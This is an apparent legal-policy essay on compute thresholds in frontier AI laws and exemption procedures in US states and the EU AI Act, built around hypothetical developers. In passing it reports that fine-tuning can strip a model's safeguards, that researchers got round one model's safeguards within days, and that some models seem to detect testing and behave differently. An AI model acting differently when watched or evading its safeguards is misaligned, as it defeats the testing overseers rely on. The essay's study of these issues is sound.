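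How many Claude models fall below the threshold depends on how compute is counted. The laws count the original training run plus any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning the developer applies to an earlier model. A company that builds each release on the last might pass 10^26 operations in total even if no single stage came near it. Kaplan's figures may or may not use this method, and a regulator relying on public estimates could not tell.

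The April 2024 text of SB 1047 partly addressed this by also covering any model that could reasonably be expected to perform as well as one trained with 10^26 operations in 2024. Brindle's model would probably have met that test, as would the strongest Claude models trained with less compute than that. By June the sponsors had replaced the test with a requirement that training cost more than $100 million, which made it easier to determine which models the bill covered but made the bill less effective at identifying dangerous ones.

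Fine-tuning causes a further mismatch, which the Assembly committee illustrated with rough numbers. Leaked details suggested that OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on about 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI said that a model's behaviour begins to change after fine-tuning on 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is about one 65-millionth as many. Someone could therefore remove a model's safeguards with too little compute to affect any legal total.

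### What a court would make of the poor fit

None of this is likely to matter under rational-basis review. The nearest precedent may be *Massachusetts Board of Retirement v. Murgia* (1976), about a law that made state police officers retire at 50. Robert Murgia had passed a thorough medical examination four months before his retirement, and nobody disputed that he could still do the job. The Supreme Court upheld the law because fitness generally declines with age, even though individual tests would have been more precise. Calder is in the same position, except that the threshold is a number of computing operations instead of an age.

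Brindle's freedom would not help Calder either, since legislatures may deal with part of a problem and leave the rest. Calder's best argument would be that the facts behind the law no longer exist, a ground for challenge that the Supreme Court accepted in *United States v. Carolene Products* (1938). Kaplan's statement is evidence for this, but courts rarely strike down economic regulation on this ground, and more compute still tends to make a model stronger when other things are equal.

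Courts tolerate proxies much less under stricter review. In *Craig v. Boren* (1976) the Supreme Court considered an Oklahoma law that let women buy weak beer at 18 but made men wait until 21. The state showed that police had arrested about 2 per cent of men aged 18 to 20 for drunk driving, against 0.18 per cent of women. A legislator could reasonably have relied on that elevenfold difference, but the Court, applying intermediate scrutiny, called the fit "unduly tenuous" because the law burdened the other 98 per cent of young men. *Craig* was about sex discrimination, and a court would not apply its test unchanged to software, but it shows how a proxy can fail when judges count the people it misclassifies.

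Gaps in a law can also count against a state when the law restricts speech. In *Brown v. Entertainment Merchants Association* (2011), the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors, partly because the state had not restricted violent cartoons. If releasing a model were speech, Calder could make the same argument about Brindle. It could also cite SB 1047, in which California's legislature drafted a bar on unreasonably dangerous models that would have left Calder alone. A state defending a flat ban at 10^26 would have to explain why it did not use that kind of bar instead.

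The state can reasonably reply that a developer can estimate, before training begins, how many computing operations it will use, whereas hazard tests come later and can miss abilities that users then discover. That justifies using compute to decide who must test and report, but it is a weaker reason to keep a model off the market after good tests have found no hazard.

This is also why poor fit is less of a legal problem for the existing laws. Calder would have to report its website, a contact method, the release date, the languages and types of output, the intended uses and any restrictions. Most companies publish that anyway, so a court would struggle to find that covering Calder by mistake burdened it much. Large developers have a stronger objection, since they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, which is closer to the climate-risk reporting that the Ninth Circuit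 doubted.

### Burdening commerce between the states

A challenger could avoid the question of speech by invoking the dormant Commerce Clause. Courts have inferred this doctrine from Congress's constitutional power over commerce among the states. It bars states from discriminating against that commerce or burdening it too heavily, even when Congress has not acted. xAI relied on it against Colorado, and a developer could use it against all three frontier laws.

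The argument starts from the laws' effect outside the states that passed them. California can regulate the reports Calder writes even if Calder trains its model in Texas and serves customers from Ohio. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) observes that the three states have effectively set a national compliance standard, because developers will operate in those states and everywhere else. Voters in the other 47 states had no say in that standard.

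The Supreme Court weakened this argument in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of breeding pigs kept in very small pens. The state imports almost all its pork, so farmers elsewhere bore nearly all the cost. They conceded that California was not favouring its own farmers, but argued that a state may not in effect regulate businesses beyond its borders. No justice accepted that as a general rule.

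The farmers also relied on an older balancing test from *Pike v. Bruce Church* (1970), under which a law fails if its burden on commerce is "clearly excessive" compared with its local benefits. They narrowly lost this argument too. Three justices thought judges have no way to weigh money against animal welfare, while four would have let the farmers try to prove their case.

California, New York and Illinois would all be in a stronger position than California was in *Ross*. New York and Illinois apply their laws only to models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. SB 53 has no such clause, though Cooley notes that California courts generally presume that state laws do not apply outside the state. The duties are also compatible. A company that reports every incident within 72 hours also meets the 15-day rule, and one framework can probably serve all three states. *Illinois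 Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes an "emerging patchwork", but differing rules are a problem under this doctrine mainly when a company cannot obey them all, or can do so only at great cost.

New York's law may be vulnerable because of its academic exemption, which Cooley describes as covering accredited colleges and universities in New York. If the clause excludes universities elsewhere, it discriminates against other states on its face, and courts treat such laws far more harshly than laws that burden in-state and out-of-state parties alike. But the plaintiff would have to be something like a Massachusetts university with a 10^26-operation model. A court that agreed could extend the exemption or strike it, and neither would help Calder.

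A flat ban on release would be more vulnerable to challenge, at least for open-weight models. The pork producers could supply California separately and keep selling their usual products elsewhere. A company that sells access through a website can try to block users in one state, though imperfectly. A developer who posts weights cannot keep them out of one state, because anyone who downloads them in Nevada can take them to California. A state that punished posting would in practice be setting the rule for the whole country. That burden would be heavy, but the benefit would also be large if the danger were real. A judge who thinks courts cannot weigh animal welfare against economic costs would find it no easier to weigh publication against the risk of a pandemic.

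### The federal campaign against state laws

On 11 December 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to challenge state AI laws that obstruct a "minimally burdensome national standard" (quoted by Davis Wright Tremaine). The order told the attorney general to create an AI Litigation Task Force solely to bring such challenges, on grounds including the burden on interstate commerce and conflict with existing federal rules. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later.

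An executive order cannot itself displace a state law. Preemption, the rule that valid federal law overrides conflicting state law, requires an act of Congress or a regulation that Congress has authorised. No federal statute sets safety duties for frontier models, so the task force would have little basis for claiming a conflict. That probably explains why the Justice Department relied on equal protection when it joined xAI's case against Colorado. The frontier laws do not classify anyone by race or sex, so the department cannot make a similar argument against them.

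As of early December 2026, neither the task force nor any company is known to have sued over SB 53, the RAISE Act or SB 315. xAI sued over a training-data law that took effect on the same day as SB 53, but not over SB 53 itself. A suit is unattractive for several reasons. The New York legislature found that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, so the laws mostly require them to continue. Few companies train models above the threshold, and the largest would have to explain in court why they object to describing catastrophic risks.

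Anyone planning to sue New York or Illinois is already late. Both laws begin to apply on 1 January 2027. In Minnesota, Judge Frank counted a delay of less than three months against xAI, and New York's amendments were more than eight months old by December.

Congress could end the dispute over state AI laws by preempting them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to strip a ten-year moratorium on enforcing those laws from a budget bill. By March 2026 the White House was again urging Congress to preempt them, according to Cooley. *The FRONTIER Act*, a House bill from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, would instead write definitions much like the states' into federal law. The bill counts unauthorised access to a model's weights as a critical incident even if it doesn't lead to death or injury, as the state laws require.

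Preemption alone would free Calder and Brindle's counterparts above the threshold from the state laws, without any evidence that Calder's model is safe. A federal replacement could give Calder a better chance to argue about its own model than it has now. If Congress put an ordinary agency in charge, without the exemption from judicial review that protects export controls, Calder could ask a court whether the agency's threshold was arbitrary and whether officials had properly considered Calder's test results.

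## Waivers and variances: when a regulator must consider an exception

Calder would have a better claim to an exemption if an agency had set the 10^26 threshold than if a legislature had written it into a statute. Since the 1950s, US courts have let agencies apply a general rule without giving everyone a hearing, partly because people could usually ask for a waiver. An applicant with a specific, well-supported request is entitled to a reasoned answer, but has no general right to a waiver, even if its model is safe.

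### Applicants who have to ask

In the 1950s, the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) adopted a rule against licensing another television station to anyone who already had five. On the same day, it dismissed an application for a Miami station from Storer Broadcasting, which had reached that limit. The Communications Act required a "full hearing" before the FCC refused an application, so Storer argued that the FCC could not use a rule to deny it a hearing.

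In *United States v. Storer Broadcasting Co.* (1956), the Supreme Court sided with the FCC. Storer had already filed objections and argued orally while the FCC was making the rule, and the Court did not think Congress wanted the agency to repeat that process for every applicant. A company over the limit would get a hearing only if its papers gave reasons, "sufficient if true", for waiving or changing the rule. On remand, the D.C. Circuit read the decision to mean that the limit had been upheld because it was "not absolute".

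The Supreme Court let Storer challenge the rule immediately because a company barred from expanding cannot plan its business. That reasoning would help a developer facing a threshold set by an agency. But Storer conceded that the FCC did not have to hold a hearing before enforcing a limit set by Congress. Calder's ban is that kind of limit, so Calder has no one to ask for an exception.

*FPC v. Texaco* (1964) concerned a Federal Power Commission rule that allowed only certain kinds of price change in natural gas producers' contracts, such as a move to a stated price on a stated date. The commission said it would reject any application that relied on other kinds. Pan American, a producer, had a contract that would reset its price to a "fair market price" every five years from 1983. The commission rejected its application without a hearing, although the Natural Gas Act said that it "shall set"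 such applications for hearing.

The Supreme Court upheld the rejection because there were thousands of gas producers, and the commission would otherwise have had to explain its objection to such clauses in hearing after hearing. The commission could turn away applicants who neither met the rule nor gave a reason to waive it. The Court did not consider whether Pan American deserved a waiver because it had never requested one. (Texaco's own petition failed because it had sued in the wrong court.) A developer that wants an exemption should therefore apply for one before it sues. The D.C. Circuit (2017) noted that FCC rules still treat an application that breaks them as defective unless it comes with a waiver request.

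### What a hard look involves

WAIT, a Chicago radio station, made the kind of request Calder would make. It shared 820 kHz with other stations during the day but had to go silent at night, when radio signals bounce off the upper atmosphere and travel much further. The FCC kept the frequency clear at night so that people in remote areas with no local station could hear one from Texas. WAIT proposed an antenna that would beam its signal away from those areas, and supplied engineering data to show that it could broadcast at night without defeating the rule's purpose. The FCC returned the application as unacceptable, partly because the plan would break the rule.

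In *WAIT Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (1969) the D.C. Circuit sent the case back, two to one. Judge Harold Leventhal pointed out that every waiver request involves breaking the rule, so an agency can't refuse one for that reason. A rule may serve the public interest in general but not in a particular case. An agency must therefore take a "hard look" at a request that is clear, specific and backed by data, and explain its decision.

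The hard look standard applies to the agency's reasoning and does not dictate the result. If an agency had set Calder's threshold and denied its request only because the model took more than 10^26 operations, the denial would fail for the same reason as the FCC's. An explanation that Calder had tested only the version it plans to release, and that a thief could retrain the model, would probably be enough.

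Calder's request would also have to be about its own model. In *Industrial Broadcasting Company v. Federal Communications Commission*, the D.C. Circuit explained that an applicant must show that its arguments differ substantially from those the agency considered when it made the rule. Any agency that adopts a compute threshold will already have heard that compute is a poor guide to danger, but it would not have considered evidence that experts retrained Calder's model for a month and still couldn't get useful help with a weapon.

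WAIT also argued that the night-time limit restricted the communication of ideas. Leventhal did not decide that question, but held that an agency may not give a serious First Amendment argument, supported by facts, the routine treatment that might be enough in an ordinary case. A university that wants to publish weights so that others can check its research should therefore state that purpose in its application, even though courts have not settled whether weights are speech.

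The dissenting judge thought the FCC had already looked hard enough at WAIT's request. He noted that WAIT's owners had bought the station in 1962 knowing that it had to stop broadcasting at night. An official could make the same argument against Calder if the limit was in force before Calder started training.

### How often refusals fall

The FCC refused WAIT again, giving fuller reasons, and in *WAIT Radio v. Federal Communications Commission* (1972) the same court upheld the refusal. Leventhal again wrote for the court, explaining that the burden on appeal is "even heavier" than the burden before the agency. WAIT had to show that the FCC's reasons were so insubstantial that refusing the waiver was an abuse of discretion.

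The FCC refused the waiver partly because WAIT's signal would interfere with the Texas station's across a crescent from Kentucky to South Dakota, where about 2.2 million people lived. They could hear other stations, but would lose a third or fourth choice so that Chicago could gain a 26th. The FCC also wanted to keep the frequency free for future uses, such as a proposed station in Maine. WAIT offered to give up its waiver if a better use appeared, but the court accepted that even a conditional waiver would create a vested interest that might be hard to remove.

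More than four years passed between the FCC's first refusal and the final ruling, longer than most AI models stay competitive. WAIT established the doctrine but did not win permission to broadcast at night. Less than four months after WAIT's first victory, the D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal of another night-time application, from a Michigan station, in *560 Broadcast Corporation v. Federal Communications Commission* (1969). No count of successful challenges is known, but they should be rare under this standard, and a successful challenger usually gets a better explanation rather than a waiver.

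### Which facts a rule can settle

Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a back condition, applied for disability benefits in 1979. The law gave benefits only to people who could not do any job that existed in significant numbers in the national economy. Until 1978 vocational experts had testified about suitable jobs case by case, and critics complained that similar claimants got different answers. The government then replaced much of this testimony with a published table, which showed whether suitable jobs existed for someone of the claimant's physical ability, age, education and work experience. For someone like Campbell, who was 52 and had done unskilled work, the table showed that suitable jobs existed.

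In *Heckler v. Campbell* (1983), the Supreme Court rejected an appeals court's requirement that the government name particular jobs Campbell could do. It held that officials must decide what each claimant can physically do based on evidence at a hearing. But the number and kinds of jobs in the economy are the same for every claimant, so the agency can settle them once by rule. The Court noted in a footnote that the applicants in *Storer* and *Texaco* could try to show that the rule should not apply to them. Campbell had at least as much protection, because officials could not use the table for someone whose limitations it did not describe.

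A compute threshold fits this division awkwardly. The average relation between compute and dangerous ability is a general fact, which an agency could settle by rule. What Calder's model can do is a particular fact, like the state of Campbell's back. If a statute told an agency to keep dangerous models off the market, and the agency banned every model above 10^26 operations, Calder could argue that the agency still had to decide whether Calder's own model was dangerous. If the statute itself told the agency to ban models above 10^26 operations, Calder could not make that argument.

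Campbell's own history shows why the second half matters. She applied again, and officials found her disabled from January 1981. Justice Brennan wrote that they had considered severe emotional complications that the judge at her first hearing had not explored. The table may have been right about the jobs even though the first decision overlooked these complications.

None of these cases quite establishes that an agency must offer waivers. Leventhal wrote only that rigid rules without waivers pose "legal difficulties". In *FCC v. WNCN Listeners Guild* (1981), the Supreme Court said that its earlier broadcasting decisions did not bar the FCC from adopting a rule without a waiver provision. The hard-look duty also depends on judicial review. Congress had exempted export controls from ordinary review, so the duty would have been little use against the 2025 export rule on model weights.

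State agencies follow state law, which can be more generous. Section 120.542 of Florida's statutes requires an agency to grant a variance or waiver if the applicant shows that it has achieved, or will achieve, the purpose of the underlying statute by other means, and that applying the rule would cause substantial hardship or be unfair. The section covers agencies' rules but not requirements in statutes, so it would not help a developer subject to a threshold that the legislature had enacted.

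### Two tests of equal safety

Regulators of physical dangers have had exemption procedures for decades. In the United States, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) grants variances from its workplace standards, and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grants exemptions from its rules.

| | Permanent workplace variance | Aviation exemption |
|---|---|---|
| Test | Workers are as safe as they would be under the standard | No adverse effect on safety, or a level of safety at least equal to the rule's; also a benefit to the public |
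| Who makes the case | The employer, by a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) | The petitioner, who must explain how the request meets the test |
| Notice to others | Employees may take part in a hearing, and the public may comment | The petitioner writes a summary for publication |
| Timing | About a year, with a temporary order possible meanwhile | Petition due 120 days before the exemption is needed |
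| How it ends | On its expiry date, or earlier if OSHA revokes it | On its expiry date, unless the FAA extends it |

The workplace test comes from a federal statute, 29 U.S.C. 655(d), which OSHA's *Occupational Safety and Health Standards* reproduces. OSHA decides on a record that can include an inspection and a hearing. If it grants a variance, it must set conditions for the employer to follow. After six months, it can change or revoke the variance on its own initiative or at the request of the employer or its workers.

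To get a variance, employers have to offer a different protection. According to *Variance Program Policies, Procedures, and Guidelines* (2024), a variance is not "an outright exemption", except for national defence. One application listed in OSHA's *Denied and Withdrawn Variance Applications for 1995-2017* came from Outfront Media, an advertising company that proposed having workers climb tall fixed ladders with ladder-safety devices instead of inside safety cages. OSHA will refuse an employer that argues only that its workplace is not dangerous, which is roughly the argument Calder wants to make about its model.

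OSHA's answers to common questions about variances list other grounds for refusal, two of which are relevant to AI. OSHA does not approve products, so a variance covers a named employer's methods at named workplaces, and no other employer can use it. OSHA also refuses variances from performance standards, because these set a goal and already let the employer choose the method. Much of the frontier AI legislation in California, New York and Illinois also leaves the method open, so a company that writes its own safety framework has little need for a variance.

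The aviation test may suit Calder better. Under the FAA's *Petition for Exemption or Rulemaking FAQ*, a petitioner can argue either that an exemption would not adversely affect safety or that it would provide at least an equal level of safety. The first argument does not obviously require a substitute precaution. Unlike an employer seeking a permanent variance, a petitioner must also show how the public would benefit. The FAA says in its *Petition For Exemption Guide* that it decides based on the specifics of each situation.

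The FAA can also make its rules stricter for one design. Under its *General Rulemaking Procedures* (2000), the agency can issue a special condition, a regulation for that design alone, if an aircraft has a novel or unusual feature that the existing rules do not adequately cover. An AI regulator with both powers could exempt Calder's harmless model above the threshold and impose duties on the Brindle model, which is below the threshold but breaks into hospital networks.

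### Would Calder's model pass?

Applied literally, the workplace test would defeat Calder. If Calder obeys the ban, the public faces no risk from the model's release, and releasing the model cannot be as safe as that. A test of equal safety works when a rule requires a precaution and a company proposes a different one. For example, the 2025 export rule required server rooms without windows, and a company could have tried to show that another design protected the weights equally well.

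For a ban, the legislature would need another point of comparison, such as the strongest model that anyone may already release. SB 1047's abandoned exemption used a comparison model in roughly this way. Suppose the state picks an existing model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations and asks Calder to show that its own is no more dangerous. A serious application would need at least the following:

- Results for both models on the same dangerous tasks, with the same tools and amount of expert help.
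- Results after experts have removed the safeguards and fine-tuned each model to bring out hidden abilities.
- Evidence that the tests can detect danger, for example by running them on a model known to have the ability in question.
- A description of the release, since selling access and posting weights carry different risks.

Even good tests are hard to interpret. Suppose evaluators try 3,000 times to get Calder's model to help with an attack, and every attempt fails. A standard statistical rule of thumb, three divided by the number of attempts, puts the true success rate below 1 in 1,000 with about 95 per cent confidence. If users then make a million similar attempts, up to about 1,000 could succeed, consistent with the test. This estimate also holds only if the evaluators' attempts resemble those of real attackers, who will reuse and share any trick that works. In June 2026 outside researchers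 reported a way round the safeguards of Anthropic's Fable 5 within three days of its release.

Engineers can load a ladder device until it breaks and expect the next one to behave similarly. But an AI model's abilities can grow after testing as users find better prompts, connect it to new tools or train it further. Some models also seem to detect when they are being tested, so a model that behaves well in a test may not do so in use.

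The workplace test would help Calder in two ways. It requires only a preponderance of the evidence, meaning that equal safety is more likely than not. That is much easier to show than SB 1047's requirement that a developer "reasonably exclude the possibility" of danger. A comparison is also easier to support than an absolute claim, because if the tests miss something in both models, some of the error cancels out. But the result depends on which model the state chooses for the comparison. If it chose Brindle's, Calder would pass easily and the public would learn very little about whether Calder's model was safe.

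The variance system's conditions would work reasonably well for a model on Calder's own servers. Calder could monitor use, report incidents and switch the model off if the regulator revoked its exemption, though by then its customers might depend on the model, as the FCC feared with WAIT's listeners. None of this works for published weights, which nobody can recall. An exemption should also lapse when Calder retrains the model, because the tests would have been run on an older version.

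### AI sandboxes

American experiments with AI exemptions have mostly been sandboxes, which are supervised trials under relaxed rules. They resemble OSHA's experimental variances, which let an employer depart from a standard while testing a new way to protect workers.

Utah created its scheme in the Artificial Intelligence Policy Act of 2024. A company can sign a regulatory mitigation agreement with the state's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, which may reduce its fines or give it time to fix a violation before the state penalises it. An agreement lasts up to 12 months, and the office can extend it once for the same period. The company must show that its product offers consumers substantial benefits that may outweigh the risks of relaxed enforcement, and that the company has a plan to control those risks. This test is easier to meet than one that requires equal safety, because a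 company can admit to some extra risk and point to the benefits.

Companies have used Utah's scheme for modest products. An early agreement covered ElizaChat, an app meant to support teenagers' mental health. Another covers Doctronic, whose AI system renews some routine prescriptions, with doctors reviewing the first 250 renewals in each class of drug. Both companies needed relief from rules written for human professionals, and neither was trying to release a new frontier model.

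Texas opened its regulatory sandbox on 1 January 2026, under the Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act. The state's Department of Information Resources can admit a company for up to 36 months, or longer for good cause, and the attorney general may not punish the company for breaking rules the state has waived. Participants report every quarter. They cannot get a waiver of the Act's core prohibitions, such as the ban on building AI systems intended to incite people to harm themselves or others. No company is known to have completed a trial in the sandbox.

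Senator Ted Cruz proposed a federal version, the SANDBOX Act, in September 2025. Companies could ask the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy for relief from federal agencies' regulations for two years at a time, up to ten years in total. The office would send each request to the agency responsible for the regulation, and could overrule that agency if it refused. The bill is not known to have become law.

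None of the three would help Calder. Utah and Texas can relax only their own rules, and neither state limits model release by compute. The federal bill covers only agency regulations, so it would not help a developer bound by a state statute, and no federal agency currently enforces a general compute limit on release. A sandbox for frontier models would also have to limit who used the model during the trial, so it could cover a hosted model but not one released with open weights.

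### Should a rule on frontier models have exceptions?

The strongest reason for exceptions is accuracy. Calder's state loses the benefits of a harmless model for no gain in safety, and an exemption would correct that error without raising the threshold for everyone. It would also give Calder a reason to pay for good tests, because the results could change the outcome. Leventhal thought that exceptions also protect rules, because a limited "safety valve" lets an agency enforce them more strictly in other cases.

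A waiver procedure would also help the state in court, because a developer with a safe model could challenge the refusal of a waiver instead of the law. A judge applying the *WAIT* standard would ask only whether the regulator had considered the evidence and given sensible reasons. The state would usually win that case, and the rule would survive even if the state lost. But the law would need to state the criteria for granting waivers, to avoid a challenge like the one to Lakewood's newsrack permits.

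Exceptions also invite lobbying. The FCC gave Fox a temporary waiver of its limits on owning different kinds of media when Fox was acquiring six television stations, and opponents challenged the waiver in the D.C. Circuit. Frontier developers are few, rich and well known to officials, some of whom want to use their models. The list of partners allowed to use Anthropic's Mythos 5 in June 2026 shows that exemptions can easily depend on negotiation. Published reasons would help, and OSHA's statute already requires them for variances. But rivals and the public can check those reasons only if they can see the evidence, which might include instructions for making the model dangerous.

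The burden of reviewing applications is different here from the one in the older cases. The government received about 2.3 million disability claims in the year before Campbell's case reached the Supreme Court, whereas a state might have a few dozen frontier models to review each year. The state could manage that number, but few experts can judge the applications, and many of them work for the companies applying. OSHA typically takes about a year to grant a variance, and a delay that long would be close to a refusal for Calder. A fast decision by an understaffed office might be worse, because it would probably rely on the company's own tests.

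Fairness supports both sides. It seems unfair to stop Calder because other large models are dangerous. But individual decisions can also be unfair, as critics of the vocational experts complained, and they favor companies that can afford six months of outside testing. A state could reduce that advantage by running the tests itself and charging each developer according to its revenue.

A regulator could reasonably exempt a hosted model on a preponderance of the evidence, with monitoring and an expiry date, but require a much higher standard of proof before anyone posts a model's weights. The state can reverse a mistaken approval only if the model is hosted.

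## The EU AI Act: rebutting the presumption of systemic risk

The EU AI Act has an exemption procedure, unlike the ban in Calder's home state. A developer whose model exceeds the Act's compute threshold can argue that the model should not be classed as posing systemic risk, and the European Commission, the EU's executive body, decides. Less is at stake than under the state ban, because a developer that loses the argument takes on extra duties but may still release its model. No developer is publicly known to have won or lost such an argument.

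### How a model enters the class

The Act's strictest rules for models cover "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), a model normally counts as general-purpose if it took more than 10^23 operations to train and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. Models that can do only a narrow set of tasks, such as forecasting the weather or transcribing speech, fall outside the definition. The developer of a very large weather model could therefore avoid the systemic-risk rules without discussing risk, but Calder could not.

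Article 51 sets out two ways for a model to be classified as a general-purpose AI model with systemic risk. A model qualifies automatically if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations has them. The Commission can also designate a model, whatever its training compute, if it judges the model's capabilities or impact to be equivalent.

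The EU threshold is a tenth of the one in California, New York and Illinois. It covers Brindle's hacking model, which none of the three state laws cover. It also covers more harmless models, so a way to rebut the presumption of systemic risk matters more.

The developer of a model classed as having systemic risk must evaluate the model, reduce its risks, report incidents and keep it secure. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the evaluation must include attempts to make the model misbehave, and the security must cover the hardware as well as the model. Open-source developers of such models lose their usual exemption from documentation rules. A developer can show that it complies by following the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, or by other means that it must justify.

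None of these duties requires a developer to get official permission before releasing a model. Developers who sign the Code promise to release a model only if they judge the remaining systemic risks acceptable, so the company applies the limit to itself, as with the American safety frameworks. The Commission can ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a particular model, which is the closest these rules come to a ban on release.

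A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of meeting the threshold or learning that it will. *Recital 112*, from the Act's explanatory text as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, explains that the reason for this rule is that developers reserve computing power in advance, so they can know the total before training ends. The Commission expects them to estimate the total before the main training run starts and report it to two significant figures, with an explanation of the method.

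### What the developer has to prove

Under Article 52, a developer may include with its notification "sufficiently substantiated arguments" that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk because of its "specific characteristics". The developer bears the burden of proof. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that significantly affects the EU market because of a model's reach or foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products built on the model.

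The simpler argument is that the model is not among the most advanced. The European Commission accepts that a model without high-impact capabilities cannot present systemic risk. It wants benchmark results, or forecasts if training has not finished, and strongly advises developers to add details such as the model's size, architecture, training data and expected use of tools. It also considers how far the compute exceeds the threshold. The arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. This is a demanding test, much like the one large platforms face when they contest numerical thresholds in EU platform law.

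The Commission can set official benchmarks by delegated act (a rule it makes under powers granted by the legislation), but it had not done so when it wrote the guidelines. Its research service has published six expert reports on categorising models (JRC, 2025). For now, developers mostly have to choose their own benchmarks and persuade officials that they are the right ones.

The level that counts as "most advanced" rises as models improve, because the Commission does not treat it as fixed. This helps developers who are well behind the leaders, but not a developer whose model is highly capable and harmless, because the comparison measures only capability. Calder's clean safety tests are therefore largely irrelevant here.

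A developer could argue that its model has high-impact capabilities but still presents no systemic risk, though this is harder than arguing that the model lacks those capabilities. The Commission accepts in principle that such a model could exist. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) supports this by reading Article 51 to make high-impact capabilities necessary but not sufficient for classification, so that a model must also present systemic risk as the Act defines it. Article 52 would make little sense otherwise, since it lets developers contest risk as well as capability.

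The Commission does not accept existing or planned safeguards as grounds for rebutting the presumption of systemic risk. It reasons that a model with safeguards still poses risks, which the developer must keep assessing and reducing. Once the model is classified as having systemic risk, the developer can count the safeguards towards its duties.

This rule seems right, because if safeguards took a model out of the class, a company could escape the duty to maintain them by pointing to them, even though safeguards can fail soon after release, as those on Anthropic's Fable 5 did. But the rule appears only in the guidelines, which do not bind developers, and the Commission gives no example of an argument of this harder kind that would succeed.

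Filtering the training data is a borderline case. Suppose Calder removes all advanced chemistry from its data so that the model never learns how to make a nerve agent. The filtering is a precaution, which suggests that it should not count, but it also changes what the model can do, and the Commission lists data curation among the facts that bear on capabilities. Calder could strengthen its case by calling the filtering a "specific characteristic" and showing that experts could not restore the missing knowledge by fine-tuning.

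### A model at 2 × 10^25 operations

Suppose Calder plans a second, cheaper language model for European customers, trained with 2 × 10^25 operations, a seventh of the compute used for its first. Training would take about 12 days on 20,000 chips.

1. On 1 March Calder reserves the chips and estimates the total at 2.0 × 10^25. It now knows that the model will exceed the threshold, so it must notify the Commission by 15 March, although the model does not exist yet.
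2. It attaches its arguments. Smaller training runs suggest that the model will solve 45 per cent of the tasks on a hard programming benchmark, where the best models solve 90 per cent, and will trail by similar margins in mathematics and science.
3. Training starts on 20 March and passes 10^25 operations about six days later. The systemic-risk duties apply from then on, because submitting arguments does not suspend them.
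4. If the Commission intends to reject the arguments, it sends Calder a draft decision and lets it see the file. Calder can reply with real test results, which it now has.
5. The Commission accepts or rejects the arguments and gives its reasons. If it accepts them, the duties end when Calder hears the news. If it rejects them, Calder should have been complying since 26 March.

Calder has to submit its arguments before it has its best evidence. California's Chamber of Commerce raised a similar objection to SB 1047. Under the AI Act, the right to reply to a draft decision partly solves this problem. A bigger weakness is that Article 52 sets no deadline for the Commission's decision. If the Commission takes six months, Calder will already have paid for most of the evaluations that the exemption was supposed to spare it.

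On these numbers, Calder ought to be able to rebut the presumption, mainly because its model's benchmark scores are poor. The model's compute is only twice the threshold, but Anthropic's recent models show that low compute is weak evidence of low ability. Calder would find it much harder to do so for its first model, at 14 times the threshold, unless that model also scored poorly.

The result is less clear if the new model trails the most advanced models in everything except chemistry, where it equals the best. The Act compares a model's "capabilities" with theirs but does not specify how many capabilities must match. An official would probably reject the arguments, since chemical incidents are among the harms that the rules address, according to The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*.

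Even if the Commission accepted Calder's arguments, Calder would have to notify it again if the facts changed substantially, for example after further training that doubled the model's programming score. The Commission could reverse its decision after such a change, or if Calder's information turned out to be misleading. A customer that fine-tuned the model would not normally take on Calder's duties. The Commission considers a company a provider in its own right only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, here about 6.7 × 10^24 operations.

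### Designation and reassessment

The Commission can designate a model on its own initiative or after an alert from the scientific panel, a group of 60 independent experts. The criteria, in Annex XIII of the Act, include test results, the number of users and the model's access to tools, according to a European Commission Q&A page. If a developer fails to notify the Commission about a model, the Commission can designate the model and fine the developer.

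*The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the state-of-the-art ability of ESM3, a protein-design model, would justify designating it even though it was trained with about 10^24 operations, a tenth of the threshold. The Commission would first have to show that ESM3 is general-purpose. This is not obvious, since the Commission's guidelines treat models of weather and physical systems as too narrow.

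A developer can ask the Commission to reassess its model six months after designation, if it gives "objective, detailed and new reasons" that have arisen since. If the Commission keeps the designation, the developer can ask again after another six months. Progress by other developers should often provide a new reason, because a model that was among the most capable when it was designated may no longer be six months later.

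Article 52 gives the right to request reassessment only to developers whose models the Commission has designated under the Annex XIII criteria. A developer that notified on time and failed to rebut the presumption has no such stated right, even if its model has since fallen far behind the most advanced models. It can still write to the Commission, but the Commission has no express duty to take the letter into account. This looks like a drafting oversight.

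### The record since 2025

Article 52 also requires the Commission to publish a list of systemic-risk models and keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. As of early December 2026, no such list is known to have been published, nor is any decision accepting or rejecting a developer's arguments or designating a model.

Developers have probably sent notifications, which have been mandatory since August 2025. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* reports that its AI Office, which supervises these models, received information and held technical talks with companies during the first year, and that most of the relevant companies had signed the Code. However, *EU AI Office would like companies to be more active on compliance* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports an official's complaint that larger providers were hesitant to share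 information.

Developers may have had little reason to seek an exemption. A company that has signed the Code already does much of what the duties require, and the duties still apply while the Commission considers its arguments. To succeed, the company must also tell a regulator that its model is not very capable. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) predicted that the threshold would matter more than the word "presumption" suggests, because it gives a definite cut-off and the Act's other terms do not. The lack of any known rebuttal is consistent with that prediction, though confidential decisions may exist.

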